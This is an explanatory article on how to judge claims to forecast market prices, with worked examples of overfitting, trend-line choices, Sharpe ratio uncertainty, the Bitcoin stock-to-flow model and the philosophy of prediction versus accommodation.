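# How to Test a Claim to Predict Market Prices: After-the-Fact Fitting and Out-of-Sample Evidence

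## What a price forecast is and what it means to test one

A price forecast is a statement about the future price of something traded on a market, such as a company's shares, a currency or a cryptocurrency. Some forecasts give a price for a particular date, some give only a direction, and many only advise buying or selling. Banks, newspaper columnists, software companies and amateurs on social media all publish them.

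Testing a forecast means comparing it with prices its maker could not have used, and checking whether it did better than a simple rival forecast and better than luck would explain. The evidence offered for claims to predict prices usually shows instead how closely a method matches prices its maker already had.

### Prices, returns and the random walk

A return is the percentage change in a price over a stated period. A share that goes from $50 to $52 in a month has a monthly return of 4 percent. Researchers often also count dividends, the cash a company pays its shareholders, as Van Nieuwerburgh and Koijen do in *Financial Economics, Return Predictability, and Market Efficiency* (2007). A $1 dividend in that month would raise the return to 6 percent.

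Price forecasts look better than they are, which is one reason to work with returns. If a share closes at 100, 101, 99 and 100 on four successive days, the rule "tomorrow's price will equal today's" is never wrong by more than about 2 percent. On a chart, its forecasts trace almost the same line as the price, one day late. Yet the rule forecasts a return of zero every day, and nobody could earn anything from it. A vendor's chart in which the forecast and the price nearly overlap may show no more skill than this rule.

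The rule is also hard to beat. In a random walk, each price is the previous price plus a random step that does not depend on earlier steps. Van Nieuwerburgh and Koijen say that information *x* predicts a return if the average return, given *x*, differs from the overall average. If no such *x* exists, the best forecast of tomorrow's return is the long-run average, whatever happened today. A predictable return can still be very uncertain, because *x* may shift the odds only a little.

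Random walks do not look random to most people, who might expect a price with an equal chance of a step up or down to stay near its starting point. A statistics textbook from Macmillan plots three simulated walks of 500 steps and notes how much they resemble stock charts. If the typical step size is 1, a walk of that length usually ends about 22 (the square root of 500) away from where it began. Along the way it produces long climbs, slumps and apparent turning points, so someone looking for trends in the chart will find them.

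Share prices tend to rise over the years, so the usual model adds a small constant, called the drift, to each step. Nau, in *Notes on the random walk model*, points out that the drift is so small compared with the daily swings that any finite stretch of history gives a poor estimate of it. If a share gains 0.03 percent on an average day, roughly 7.5 percent a year, and its daily returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of 1 percent, it rises on about 51 days in 100. Currencies may have no drift at all. In the sample of daily exchange rates used in *Simple forecasting models*, a Duke University teaching page, the average daily change was a tenth of its standard error, the margin by which chance alone typically moves an estimate.

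### Why competition leaves so little to predict

The standard explanation for why price changes are hard to predict is that traders act on what they learn. Suppose a share trades at $100 and a few traders find out about a contract that makes it worth $110. They keep buying until the price is close to $110, and after that the contract is no reason to expect a further rise. *Gene Fama's Nobel Prize* (Cochrane, 2013) describes this as a natural result of competition where information is cheap and anyone can trade. Further price changes come from news. Econlib, an online economics library, explains that these changes are random because new information is as likely to be worse than traders expected as better.

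Economists call a market efficient with respect to some information when nobody can use that information to earn more than a fair reward for the risk they take. Eugene Fama, whose work made the idea central to finance, says in *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?* that the market is efficient for almost everybody, because their information is already in the price. He makes an exception for company insiders.

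Competition also weakens price patterns. If a share reliably rose on Fridays, traders would buy it on Thursdays, which would raise the Thursday price and shrink the Friday gain. Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, conclude that stable forecasting patterns are unlikely to last and will "self-destruct" once many investors find them. This makes testing harder, because a pattern may have been real ten years ago and be gone today even if the person who found it was careful and honest. Timmermann (2018), in *Forecasting Methods in Finance*, adds that returns have a low ratio of signal to noise, so the predictable part is small compared with the rest.

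None of this proves that every forecast must fail. Efficiency is a matter of degree and depends on the cost of trading. A pattern worth 0.05 percent per trade can survive indefinitely if each trade costs 0.1 percent, since nobody gains by exploiting it. Returns over several years also seem to be partly predictable. Cochrane's explanation is that people worry about their jobs in a recession and will hold risky shares only at low prices, which lead to higher returns later. Van Nieuwerburgh and Koijen regard the evidence for this predictability as controversial, partly because measures such as the ratio of dividends to price have forecast poorly on new data. According to *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy* (2026), models that forecast the size of a return badly can still have some success with its sign.

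The theory does help in judging how much accuracy is plausible. A forecaster could plausibly have a small edge in predicting next week's return, but a claim to predict tomorrow's direction correctly 90 percent of the time is implausible, because anyone with such a method could trade on it until the pattern disappeared.

### Ten prices and an eleventh

A curve can fit past prices closely and still forecast badly, as an invented example shows. Suppose a share closes on ten successive days at 100, 103, 101, 100, 101, 103, 105, 104, 102 and 105 dollars. One analyst draws the straight line that comes closest to these prices. It has two adjustable numbers, a starting level of about 100.1 and a slope of about 0.42 dollars a day. Another fits a fifth-degree polynomial, a curve that has six adjustable numbers and can bend up and down several times. On the eleventh day the share closes at 106.

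| | Straight line | Wiggly curve |
|---|---|---|
| Typical miss on the ten prices | $1.32 | $0.15 |
| Largest miss on the ten prices | $2.08 | $0.34 |
| Forecast for day 11 | $104.73 | $124.07 |
| Miss on day 11 | $1.27 | $18.07 |

On the first ten days, the curve is easily the better fit. It follows the bumps on days 2 and 7 and the dips on days 4 and 9. It then climbs steeply from 102 back to 105 on day 10, and keeps climbing after the last price. The bumps were accidents of those ten days, but the curve was fitted to them as if they were a pattern.

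The ten prices are in-sample data, the data used to build, tune or choose a method. The eleventh is out-of-sample because it was used for none of these. Overfitting means matching the accidents of one stretch of data. In *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*, Bailey, Ger and colleagues describe two ways to overfit. One is to use a model more complex than the data can support, as the second analyst did. The other is to try many variations of a simple model and present only the one that fits best. The second analyst's curve had six adjustable numbers, and *The Dangers of Backtesting*, a textbook chapter, repeats the mathematician John von Neumann's joke that he could fit an elephant with four and make it wiggle its trunk with a fifth.

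The example is too neat in two ways. First, polynomials give extreme values just outside their data, so anyone would notice that 124 was absurd. More refined methods, including most machine-learning programs, can overfit just as badly while producing sensible-looking forecasts, say 103 instead of 106, and the fault shows only after someone has scored many of them. Second, a single day doesn't prove the straight line right. Its slope may also be an accident, and a forecast of no change from 105 missed by only a dollar, less than either analyst's forecast.

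Most claims about trading rest on a backtest, a longer version of the same exercise that simulates how a method would have done on past prices. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) use the example of a popular rule, which is to own a share whenever its average price over the last few days is above its average over some longer period. To backtest the rule, a program computes both averages for each past day, notes whether the rule would have held the share, and adds up the gains and losses.

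That result, like the wiggly curve's score on its first ten days, is in-sample if the analyst chose 10 and 50 days because that pair earned the most on these same prices. Applying the rule to later prices gives an out-of-sample result, provided that each forecast uses only information available on its date. This condition is easy to break. *The Dangers of Backtesting* describes analysts who look at the out-of-sample result, adjust a setting and run the test again, until the new data has become part of the data they used to build the method. Walk-forward testing, which refits a method repeatedly as the simulated date advances, limits some errors of this kind.

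### The Sharpe ratio and its margin of error

Profit alone is a poor measure of a trading method, since anyone can raise the average profit by taking bigger risks. The usual measure is the Sharpe ratio, which the economist William Sharpe describes in his *Articles and Papers* as return per unit of risk. It is the average return above the risk-free rate (what a government bill pays) divided by the standard deviation of returns, stated per year. If a method averages 10 percent a year with a standard deviation of 12 percent, and government bills pay 4 percent, its Sharpe ratio is (10 − 4) / 12 = 0.5. A riskier method that averages 16 percent with a standard deviation of 40 percent has a ratio of 0.3.

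With monthly figures, the same calculation gives a monthly ratio, which analysts multiply by the square root of 12 to get the yearly one. An average of 0.5 percent a month above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 3.46 percent, gives a monthly ratio of 0.144 and a yearly ratio of 0.144 × √12, or 0.5 again. Lo (2002) warns in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* that this shortcut is not valid in general. It works when monthly returns are independent of one another but can mislead when they are linked.

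Any Sharpe ratio computed from results is an estimate, and a very rough one over short periods. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues give a formula for its uncertainty. If the true ratio is zero, meaning that the method earns nothing beyond the risk-free rate, the measured yearly ratio follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard error of about 1 divided by the square root of *y*, the number of years of results.

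| Years of results | Standard error | Chance of showing 0.5 or more | Chance of showing 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 31% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 24% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 13% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 6% | 0.1% |

A worthless method measured once, after a year, has about a one in six chance of showing a ratio of 1 or better. Picking the best of many tries makes a high ratio far more likely.

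More frequent data does not make the yearly ratio more precise. For a worthless method with *q* returns a year over *y* years, the ratio per period has a standard error of 1/√(*yq*). Converting it to a yearly figure multiplies it by √*q*, so *q* cancels out, and ten years of daily results give the same standard error as ten years of monthly results. A yearly ratio of 0.5 is two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for taking a result seriously, only after about 16 years. Even then it need not reflect any forecasting, because holding shares through a good period also produces a positive ratio.

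### The claims in circulation

Chart readers look for shapes in past prices and infer what comes next. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues list terms that chart readers use, such as Fibonacci ratios and pivot points, and judge that although these sound mathematical, their use in finance is almost always unsound. The evidence for chart reading is usually a chart with lines drawn after the price has turned. A similar method fits a formula that gives the price as a function of the date, or of some quantity such as the number of bitcoins in existence. Its promoters point to how well the formula matches the whole price history, but all of that history is in-sample, meaning it was used to fit the formula.

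Sellers of trading rules offer a backtest, often with a steeply rising profit line and a Sharpe ratio, but seldom say how many versions they tried. Academic journals have often allowed this omission too, according to Math Investor's *The rise of quantitative investing*. Machine-learning tools, which learn patterns from past prices, tend to come with an accuracy percentage or a plot of forecast against actual prices. The percentage may well come from data the developers set aside, but a buyer can rarely find out how often they reused that data.

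People now also ask chatbots whether a share will rise. The evidence offered for these predictions is usually a screenshot of a correct answer, or a test on past events that may appear in the model's training data. Gurus list their successful calls. Cochrane notes that the records of professional fund managers are hard to judge because "you only hear from the winners."

Someone judging a claim to predict market prices can first find out whether its maker devised the explanation behind it before or after seeing the prices it explains. The next step is to state the claim precisely enough that it could be proved wrong, and to choose a simple forecast it has to beat. The judge can then look for a test on past data the method has not seen, count the versions its maker tried, and consider how much of their backtested performance similar methods have kept on later data. If the method uses a language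 model, the judge also needs to check whether the test period begins after the model's training text ends. If a person or product already has a record of live forecasts, the judge needs to know whether the record is complete and how much of it luck could explain. The last and most demanding check is a forward test, on prices that did not yet exist when the method was fixed.

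## Why an explanation found afterwards fits so easily

A trend line is about the simplest explanation of a price that can be added to a chart afterwards. Chart readers draw a line through two or more low points of a rising price and extend it to the right. As long as the price stays above the line, they call the upward trend intact. When the price drops below it, they say the trend has broken, and many of them sell. Whoever draws the line makes several choices that the finished chart doesn't show, though the line looks objective because anyone can check that it passes through the lows.

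### One share, 54 answers

Suppose a share made five clear lows over the past year: $50 in week 4, $56 in week 15, $55 in week 24, $64 in week 37 and $70 in week 46. It is now week 52, the share trades at $71, and its owner wants to know whether the upward trend is intact.

Any two lows define a line, so five lows give ten lines. The line through the lows of weeks 15 and 24 falls, and the other nine rise. The author must then pick a scale. On an ordinary scale, equal vertical distances represent equal amounts of money. On a logarithmic scale they represent equal percentage changes, so a straight line means steady percentage growth. A line through the same two lows therefore gives a different value for today on each scale.

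| Lows joined | Line today, ordinary scale | Line today, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 4 and 15 | $76.2 | $82.0 |
| Weeks 4 and 24 | $62.0 | $62.9 |
| Weeks 4 and 37 | $70.4 | $71.6 |
| Weeks 4 and 46 | $72.9 | $73.4 |
| Weeks 15 and 37 | $69.5 | $70.1 |
| Weeks 15 and 46 | $72.7 | $73.1 |
| Weeks 24 and 37 | $74.4 | $76.2 |
| Weeks 24 and 46 | $74.1 | $74.8 |
| Weeks 37 and 46 | $74.0 | $74.3 |

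With the share at $71, the line through weeks 4 and 37 is intact on the ordinary scale and broken on the logarithmic one. The author also has to decide how far below the line the price must close to count as a break. Some chart readers count any close below the line, while others wait for a close 1 percent or 3 percent below it to avoid false alarms. Nine lines, two scales and three thresholds make 54 ways to answer the owner's question. The trend has broken in 34 of them and is intact in 20.

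The start date matters as much. A chart that begins in week 20 contains only the last three lows, and all 18 answers it allows are "broken". A chart that begins in week 1 also allows the line through weeks 4 and 24, which is intact under every rule. A stricter author might reject any line with prices below it between its two lows. Five lines pass that test and give 30 answers, 24 "broken" and six "intact", so an author can still get either answer.

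The author can also redraw a trend line after the price breaks it. In week 24, the price fell to $55, below the line through weeks 4 and 15, which stood at $60.9. The author could have announced the end of the trend, or drawn a flatter line through weeks 4 and 24 and said that the trend had merely slowed. The flatter line looks right today because the share later rose to $71, but if it had fallen to $40, announcing the end would look right. Someone drawing the line in week 52 already knows what the price did and can choose the explanation that fits.

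The count leaves out both lines across the highs and the choice between closing prices and daily lows. Including them would make it several times larger.

The statistician George Barnard described the extreme form of this problem in 1972, when he noted that every hypothesis has a rival that fits better, namely that "things just had to turn out the way they actually did." The statistics blog post *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014) illustrates this with a coin. If the coin is fair, any particular sequence of 20 tosses has a probability of about one in a million. If the coin was bound to land exactly as it did, the sequence has a probability of 1. This second hypothesis fits the 20 tosses perfectly but doesn't help predict toss 21.

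### Can people tell a real chart from a random one?

If chart patterns carried information about future prices, a real chart ought to differ from one made with random numbers. In 1959 Harry Roberts of the University of Chicago plotted accumulated random numbers and got a chart much like that of the Dow Jones index. The blog The Investment Scientist repeats a story from the investment author Larry Swedroe that Roberts started his random charts at $40, presented them as unnamed shares and asked leading chart readers whether to buy or sell. The story is weak evidence because it is second-hand. Even if it is true, giving advice when asked does not show that the chart readers would mistake a random chart for a real one.

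In 1978, Arditti and McCollough tested whether investment analysts could tell real price charts from random ones. For each of five well-known shares, they gave the analysts one chart of real prices and two of random series, without identifying the company or the period. The analysts could not consistently pick the real one. Another experiment suggests why people see trends anyway. Kroll, Levy and Rapoport (1988) had 40 subjects choose repeatedly between two assets whose returns came from a random-number generator. The subjects knew this and could check it, yet many kept forming and dropping theories about trends that did not exist.

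Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2010) found the contrary result with an online game, described in *Is It Real, or Is It Randomized?*. Players saw two moving charts, one of real prices and the other of the same price changes in shuffled order, and picked the one they thought was real. Shuffling keeps the average change and the size of the swings but destroys any pattern over time. The game told players at once whether they were right. In eight contests, covering assets from gold to the Nasdaq index, 78 players made 8,015 guesses. They beat chance in every contest, and in six of the eight, random guessing would do as well less than once in 100,000 attempts.

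The number of guesses explains part of the disagreement with earlier work. Keogh and Kasetty (2003) asked 12 business professors to sort six charts into three random walks and three real shares. The professors were right 55.6 percent of the time, not significantly better than guessing. In the game's contest on the exchange rate between the Canadian and US dollars, 26 players made 910 choices and got 506 right, also 55.6 percent. With that many guesses, the probability of doing so well by luck is 0.04 percent. Twelve professors made too few guesses to show an edge of that size, if they had one.

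Feedback probably explains more. One player wrote that the two charts were impossible to tell apart at first, but that a pattern soon emerged. The real chart was smoother than the shuffled one in some contests and rougher in others. Players who worked in finance scored 73.6 percent, barely above the 72.2 percent for the rest. In a follow-up with new players, *What do humans perceive in asset returns?* (2014), the same researchers compared the first fifth of each player's guesses with the last fifth. Accuracy rose in seven of the eight contests with shuffled charts and fell from 79 to 59 percent in the eighth.

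The follow-up also replaced the shuffled charts with fakes that were harder to spot, random series in which each return depended slightly on the one before, to the same degree as in the real data. Players still clearly beat chance in five of the eight contests, so they were evidently using more than the link between one return and the next.

So people can learn to tell real charts from random ones, contrary to a common claim, but this doesn't show that they can forecast prices. The players learned how rough or smooth a certain kind of chart was, which describes the size and rhythm of its movements. Someone can recognize a real gold chart in a second without knowing whether gold will rise next. The players also found out whether they were right after each guess, about 35 times in a contest. A chart reader who draws lines through past turning points gets no such correction, because the lines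 always fit those points.

### The chart readers' best case

Chart readers can reply that this criticism is about vagueness, and that precise definitions would solve the problem. In *Foundations of Technical Analysis* (2000), Lo, Mamaysky and Wang wrote exact definitions of ten popular patterns and had a computer search for them in US share prices from 1962 to 1996.

The best-known pattern is the head-and-shoulders, three peaks with the highest in the middle, which chart readers take as a sign that the price will fall. The program first smoothed the prices by averaging each day with its neighbors, giving nearer days more weight, so that small wobbles did not count as peaks. It then looked for a peak, a trough, a higher peak, a trough and a final peak, all within 38 trading days. The two outer peaks had to lie within 1.5 percent of their average, and the two troughs within 1.5 percent of theirs.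 After a pattern ended, the program waited three days, so that it used only prices a trader could have known, and then recorded the next day's return.

The researchers could choose how strongly to smooth the data. Several professional chart readers found the curves from the standard statistical method too smooth, so the researchers cut the averaging range to 0.3 times the standard value. They admit that this was ad hoc. But they chose the value before running the tests and did not change it afterwards, which people who draw trend lines can seldom say they have done.

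Random walks alone did not explain the patterns. The program found 1,611 head-and-shoulders among shares on the New York and American exchanges, against 577 in simulated random walks with the same average and variability. Broadening tops, where the peaks rise and the troughs fall, were rarer in real prices than in simulated ones, at 725 against 1,227. After seven of the ten patterns, the distribution of next-day returns on these exchanges differed significantly from that of ordinary days. On Nasdaq, it differed significantly after all ten.

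This is the strongest evidence of its kind for chart patterns, but a difference in the distribution of returns does not necessarily make their direction predictable. After a head-and-shoulders, the average next-day return was 0.038 standard deviations below normal. For a share that typically moves 2 percent a day, that is less than 0.08 percent, which trading costs could easily exceed. With 1,611 cases, the gap is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of two. Returns after the pattern were also about 13 percent less spread out than usual, and the test would detect that even if the direction were pure chance. Double tops, another supposed sign of a fall, preceded returns slightly above average. Lo and colleagues warn that an informative pattern does not guarantee a profitable trade, and that their tests assume independent returns, which is unrealistic for share prices.

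Other researchers have tested whether the same pattern is profitable, with mixed results. Carol Osler's program searched 100 US shares from 1962 to 1993, and trades based on the head-and-shoulders lost 0.24 percent on average, according to a summary by the investment research site CXO Advisory. When Osler and Kevin Chang applied a similar program to six currencies, the pattern made significant profits in two. *The Predictive Power of “Head-and-Shoulders” Price Patterns* reports risk-adjusted gains of 5 to 7 percent a year in US shares from 1990 to 1999, after filters were added based on price patterns that a chart reader considered typical. Some of that gain came from picking shares that were already doing badly, and such shares have tended to keep doing badly with or without a pattern.

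Exact definitions make chart reading testable, but someone still has to choose the definition, and three reasonable ones gave a loss, a partial success and a large gain.

### A formula for the price of Bitcoin

A formula that covers a whole price history seems to leave less room for choice than a line on a chart. The most famous one for Bitcoin is the stock-to-flow model, which the pseudonymous investor PlanB (2019) presented in *Modeling Bitcoin's Value with Scarcity*. PlanB argued that scarcity drives value and measured scarcity by dividing the existing stock of a good by its yearly production. The world's gold equals about 62 years of mining, so its stock-to-flow ratio is 62. Silver's ratio is 22. In March 2019 there were 17.5 million bitcoins and about 0.7 million new ones a year, a ratio of 25.

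Bitcoin's ratio rises on a schedule. Its software issues new coins at a fixed rate and cuts that rate in half about every four years, an event called a halving. Each halving roughly doubles the ratio. PlanB computed the ratio and the total market value of all bitcoins for each of the 111 months from December 2009 to February 2019, took logarithms of both, and fitted a straight line:

ln(market value) = 3.3 × ln(stock-to-flow) + 14.6

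Without logarithms, market value is proportional to the ratio raised to the power 3.3, so doubling the ratio multiplies the value by 2 to the power 3.3, or almost ten. The halving of May 2020 would take the ratio to about 50. From this, PlanB predicted a market value of $1 trillion, or $55,000 a coin, at a time when a coin cost about $4,000.

The line accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the logarithm of market value (its R-squared). PlanB reported a p-value of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ and concluded that the probability that the relationship arose by chance was close to zero.

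An R-squared of 95 percent is less impressive than it sounds when the values range from $10,000 to $100 billion, a factor of ten million. If the logarithms were spread evenly over this range, the unexplained 5 percent of the variation would amount to a typical error of a factor of about 2.8. A forecast of $55,000 would then mean roughly $19,000 to $156,000, with about a one in three chance that the actual value would fall outside that range.

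The comparison with gold and silver has the same weakness. PlanB reports that both metals are in line with the model, which "gives extra confidence". For gold's ratio of 62, the published equation gives a value of $1.8 trillion, while PlanB's own figure for gold is $8.5 trillion. For silver it gives $59 billion, against an actual $308 billion. Both results are too low by a factor of about five, which looks small on a chart that covers a factor of ten million.

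PlanB also made free choices about the data. PlanB left the first million coins out of the stock as a rough allowance for lost ones, and calls this arbitrary. Regular price data start only in July 2010, so PlanB estimated prices for the months before that from a handful of early ones, including the sale of 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas worth $41. Those months have the lowest prices in the sample, which puts them at one end of the line, where a few points strongly affect its slope.

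### Why two rising series match

Two series that both rise over time will match closely even if they have nothing to do with each other. Economists call this spurious regression. Suppose a steady rise accounts for 97.5 percent of the variation in each of two series, and the leftover movements are unrelated. The R-squared between them is then 0.975 × 0.975, or about 95 percent. For example, the logarithm of Bitcoin's value between 2010 and 2019 would have matched a growing child's height fairly well.

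Two series can look related even if neither has a steady trend. Over any limited stretch, two unrelated random walks may both seem to have one. In 1974, Granger and Newbold generated pairs of independent random walks of 50 steps and ran the ordinary test for a relationship on each pair. The test found a "significant" relationship in about three-quarters of the pairs, when it should have done so in one out of 20.

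PlanB's p-value comes from the same ordinary test. It is the probability of seeing a fit at least this close if there were no relationship and each month's deviation from the line were independent of the others. But the deviations are not independent, because each month's price is last month's price plus a change. If Bitcoin stood at three times the formula's value in one month, it was likely to stand well above it the next month too, so 111 months contain far less information than 111 separate experiments. The published p-value of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ also doesn't match the sample size. With an R-squared of 95 percent, it corresponds to only 26 or 27 independent points, whereas 111 would give about 10⁻⁷², and neither p-value shows whether scarcity sets the price.

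Anyone can work out years ahead roughly what the ratio will be on a given date, so a good fit with the ratio may be little more than a good fit with time. A rival formula, the Bitcoin power law, uses only the number of days since Bitcoin began. Unlike time, the ratio jumps at each halving. The 111 months included two halvings, in 2012 and 2016, and these were the two chances to distinguish the theory from a simple upward trend. PlanB describes an almost immediate price adjustment after the first, which fits the theory, and a much slower one after the second. PlanB explained the delay afterwards, suggesting that a rival cryptocurrency and a large hack may have caused it.

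Some rising series really are linked, as wages and prices are. If two series have a lasting link, a gap between them tends to close again, so the link can be tested by checking whether gaps close in later data.

### What happened to the forecast

PlanB did make a forecast, and called the period after the halving "a great out of sample test". The halving took place in May 2020, and Bitcoin passed $55,000 in February 2021, well within the one or two years PlanB had allowed. The price was then almost fourteen times what it had been when the article appeared. This success is stronger evidence than the R-squared, because PlanB fitted the line before those prices existed.

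By then PlanB had raised the target to $288,000 for the period up to the next halving, based on a second version of the model published in April 2020. In June 2021 PlanB also used a separate method to give worst-case prices of $98,000 for the end of November and $135,000 for the end of December. Bitcoin ended those months at about $57,000 and $46,000. It had peaked near $69,000 in November and was below $16,000 a year later, although the stock-to-flow ratio had kept rising. It never reached $74,000 before the halving of April 2024.

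The gap between Bitcoin's price and the original equation widened after the 2024 halving. PlanB's rule that each halving multiplies market value by ten implied a value of $10 trillion, or about $500,000 a coin. The highest price by the end of 2025 was about $126,000, reached in October 2025, and Bitcoin entered 2026 below $90,000.

One correct prediction followed by several large misses is a poor record for a relationship that supposedly had almost no chance of being an accident. Anyone can fit the line again with the new prices included, which is the same as redrawing a trend line after the price has broken it. The slope would be lower, but the R-squared would probably still be high because the early years widen the range of the data so much.

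### Does it matter which came first?

Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about whether evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) sets out the distinction most of them now use. A hypothesis accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without such design. A hypothesis can therefore predict data that were already known. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein's theory of gravity explained it, but it counts as a prediction because Einstein seemingly did not use it to build the theory. Similarly, share prices from 2005 can test a trading method devised today, provided they played no part in devising it. This may be hard to ensure if the person devising the method remembers what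 markets did in the past, such as in 2008.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell, who thought a surprising prediction could not come true by chance, and John Stuart Mill, who thought such successes impressed only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes sided with Mill. He argued that when a theory predicted something, its author usually had other reasons for proposing it, and that those reasons are what support the theory. A guess made without such reasons gains no support from having come before the evidence.

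Patrick Maher gives the example of a coin tossed 100 times. One person watches the first 99 tosses, recites the results and predicts heads on toss 100. Another writes down all 100 results in advance, also with heads on toss 100, and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone would trust the second person's prediction more. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly by luck is about one in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person very probably has a method that works. On Maher's account, a successful prediction is valuable because it is evidence of a reliable method.

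Hitchcock and Sober (2004) give the account most relevant to prices in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor builds a theory on the first part and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees all the data before building hers. Annie may have overfitted the data without knowing it. Penny could have overfitted only the first part, and her accurate predictions are evidence that she did not, since a theory fitted to chance patterns there would probably have failed on the rest.

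They argue that prediction has no advantage if a judge can inspect both theories and measure their tendency to overfit, because the history of how each scientist worked then adds no further evidence. One such measure, developed by Hirotugu Akaike, takes the logarithm of the probability that a model's best-fitting version gives to the data and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. A higher score means better expected accuracy on new data.

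The ten share prices from the previous section show how Akaike's measure can mislead when there are few data points. If the misses follow a bell curve, and we leave out a constant that both models share, the straight line scores −2.8 − 2 = −4.8 and the wiggly curve scores 18.7 − 6 = 12.7, so the curve wins. But Akaike's formula assumes many data points for each parameter, and ten prices are far too few for six parameters. A standard correction for small samples reverses the ranking, to −7.8 for the line and −16.3 for the curve. An analyst who had never heard of the correction would have chosen the curve in good faith, but would still have discovered the mistake when its forecast for the eleventh day was wrong by $18.

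Lee objects to inferring from Penny's success that her method was good. The inference needs two comparisons of probabilities, and Lee sees no good reason to accept the second. Lee also finds that the reasoning has a consequence that favors accommodation. Annie has a practical advantage as well, because she used more data, and a careful analyst with 20 years of returns will usually estimate something better than an equally careful one with 10. Holding data back leaves less information for the estimate, and it is worthwhile only when there is a real risk of overfitting.

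Others hold that only the way a theory uses its data matters, not the order of events. John Worrall defends this view in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, where he separates a theory's core claim from the numbers that the core leaves open. Data used to set those numbers support the finished theory only if the core has independent support. In the stock-to-flow model, the core is that scarcity drives value, and the open numbers are 3.3 and 14.6. The 111 months of data are good evidence that, if scarcity drives value through a formula of this kind, the slope was about 3.3 in that period, but they are hardly evidence that scarcity does drive value.

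A claim fitted to data afterwards can be sound. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, gives the example of averaging a class's test scores and then announcing the average. That claim is built from the data, but it is secure because it would not fit if it were false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with a study that compared many childhood experiences with many later habits and found some strong links. With so many pairs to choose from, a few links would look strong even if none were real. The 54 trend lines are much more like the study than the class average.

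Dellsén adds an advantage of accommodation that the others overlook. Someone who builds a theory around existing data has less reason to tamper with the data than someone who has already published a prediction that the data will test. This hardly matters for exchange prices, which thousands of people record independently, but it matters more when the data are a forecaster's own list of past calls.

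Most people judging a price forecast are in the situation where Hitchcock and Sober give prediction the most weight. The buyer of a trading tool sees the fit but not the choices behind it. A good fit to old prices could be informative if the buyer could inspect those choices. Otherwise, the buyer learns more from one dated forecast than from a close fit to ten years of past prices.

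## Stating the claim so that it can fail, and choosing what it must beat

A dated forecast gives a buyer better evidence than a good fit to past prices only if the forecaster has also said beforehand what would count as a miss. Advertisements for price predictions usually leave this out, so the seller can decide afterwards whether the forecast was right.

### Popper on taking a risk

The philosopher Karl Popper (1957) says in the lecture *Science* that in Vienna in 1919 he became interested in how science differs from its imitations. He noticed that admirers of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler found confirmation of their theories everywhere. He once told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler, who had not seen the child, immediately explained the case by feelings of inferiority and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper suspected that the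 earlier cases had been no better as evidence, since Adler could have explained any case in the same way. For example, Adler's theory could use feelings of inferiority to explain both a man who tries to drown a child and a man who dies trying to save one.

Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that stars whose light passes close to the sun would appear slightly out of place, which astronomers could check during an eclipse. If the stars had stayed where they were, the theory would have been wrong. Popper concluded that confirmations are easy to find for nearly any theory, and that they count only if they come from a risky prediction, one that people would not have made without the theory. He also held that a good theory rules things out, and that a theory no conceivable event could refute is not scientific.

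This tests whether a claim can be checked, not whether it is true. Popper thought that Freud and Adler had probably seen some things correctly. A vague forecaster may also have real skill, but neither the forecaster nor anyone else can find out.

Claims also differ in how testable they are, depending on how much they rule out. "The share will move" rules out almost nothing, "the share will rise" rules out about half of what could happen, and "the share will close between $104 and $106 on Friday" rules out most of it. Bailey and colleagues give an example of a forecast that is easy to score. It predicts that a contract on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, will be around 1,600 at Friday's close, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A close of 1,620 would be four standard deviations away, and a miss at least that large should happen about once in 16,000 forecasts if the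 errors follow a bell curve. Very few trading methods produce forecasts like this. Most produce only a "buy" or "strong buy" signal, with no stated price, confidence or holding period.

### Rewriting an advertisement

Suppose a company advertises: "AI signals, 82% accurate! Our system now says STRONG BUY on US stocks. Big upside ahead." No change in share prices could show this is false. Someone judging the claim can ask the company to replace each vague phrase with something outsiders can score.

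| Item | In the advertisement | A version anyone can score |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | "US stocks" | The S&P 500 |
| Quantity | "Upside" | The percentage change from one day's close to the next |
| Horizon | "Ahead" | One trading day, with each signal published half an hour before the first close |
| Threshold | "Strong buy" | "Up" means a change above zero, "down" means zero or less |
| Price source | Missing | The closing values published by the company that runs the index |
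| Failure | Missing | Fewer than 150 correct signals out of the next 200 |
| Later changes | Missing | No edits or deletions, and a missing signal counts as wrong |

The quantity matters because a seller can define "accurate" in a way that requires no skill. Suppose the seller always says "buy" and counts a signal as correct if the price rises 1 percent before it falls 4.5 percent. On a random walk without drift, the chance of reaching the nearer level first is 4.5 / (1 + 4.5), or 82 percent, so the seller can truthfully advertise that accuracy. On average, nine of every 11 signals gain 1 percent and two lose 4.5 percent, so the gains and losses cancel out.

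The price source matters less for a share index than for a cryptocurrency, which trades on many exchanges at slightly different prices. If someone forecasts that a coin will touch $100,000, and it peaks at $100,040 on one exchange and $99,970 on another, they can later pick the exchange that makes the forecast correct.

A system that is right 82 percent of the time should get 164 of 200 signals right, give or take about 5. It would fall below the failure line of 150 in only about one such test in 200, so the rule is fair to a seller whose claim is true. A seller whose real accuracy is 54 percent would expect 108 correct signals and have practically no chance of reaching 150. Testing a smaller claimed advantage takes many more forecasts.

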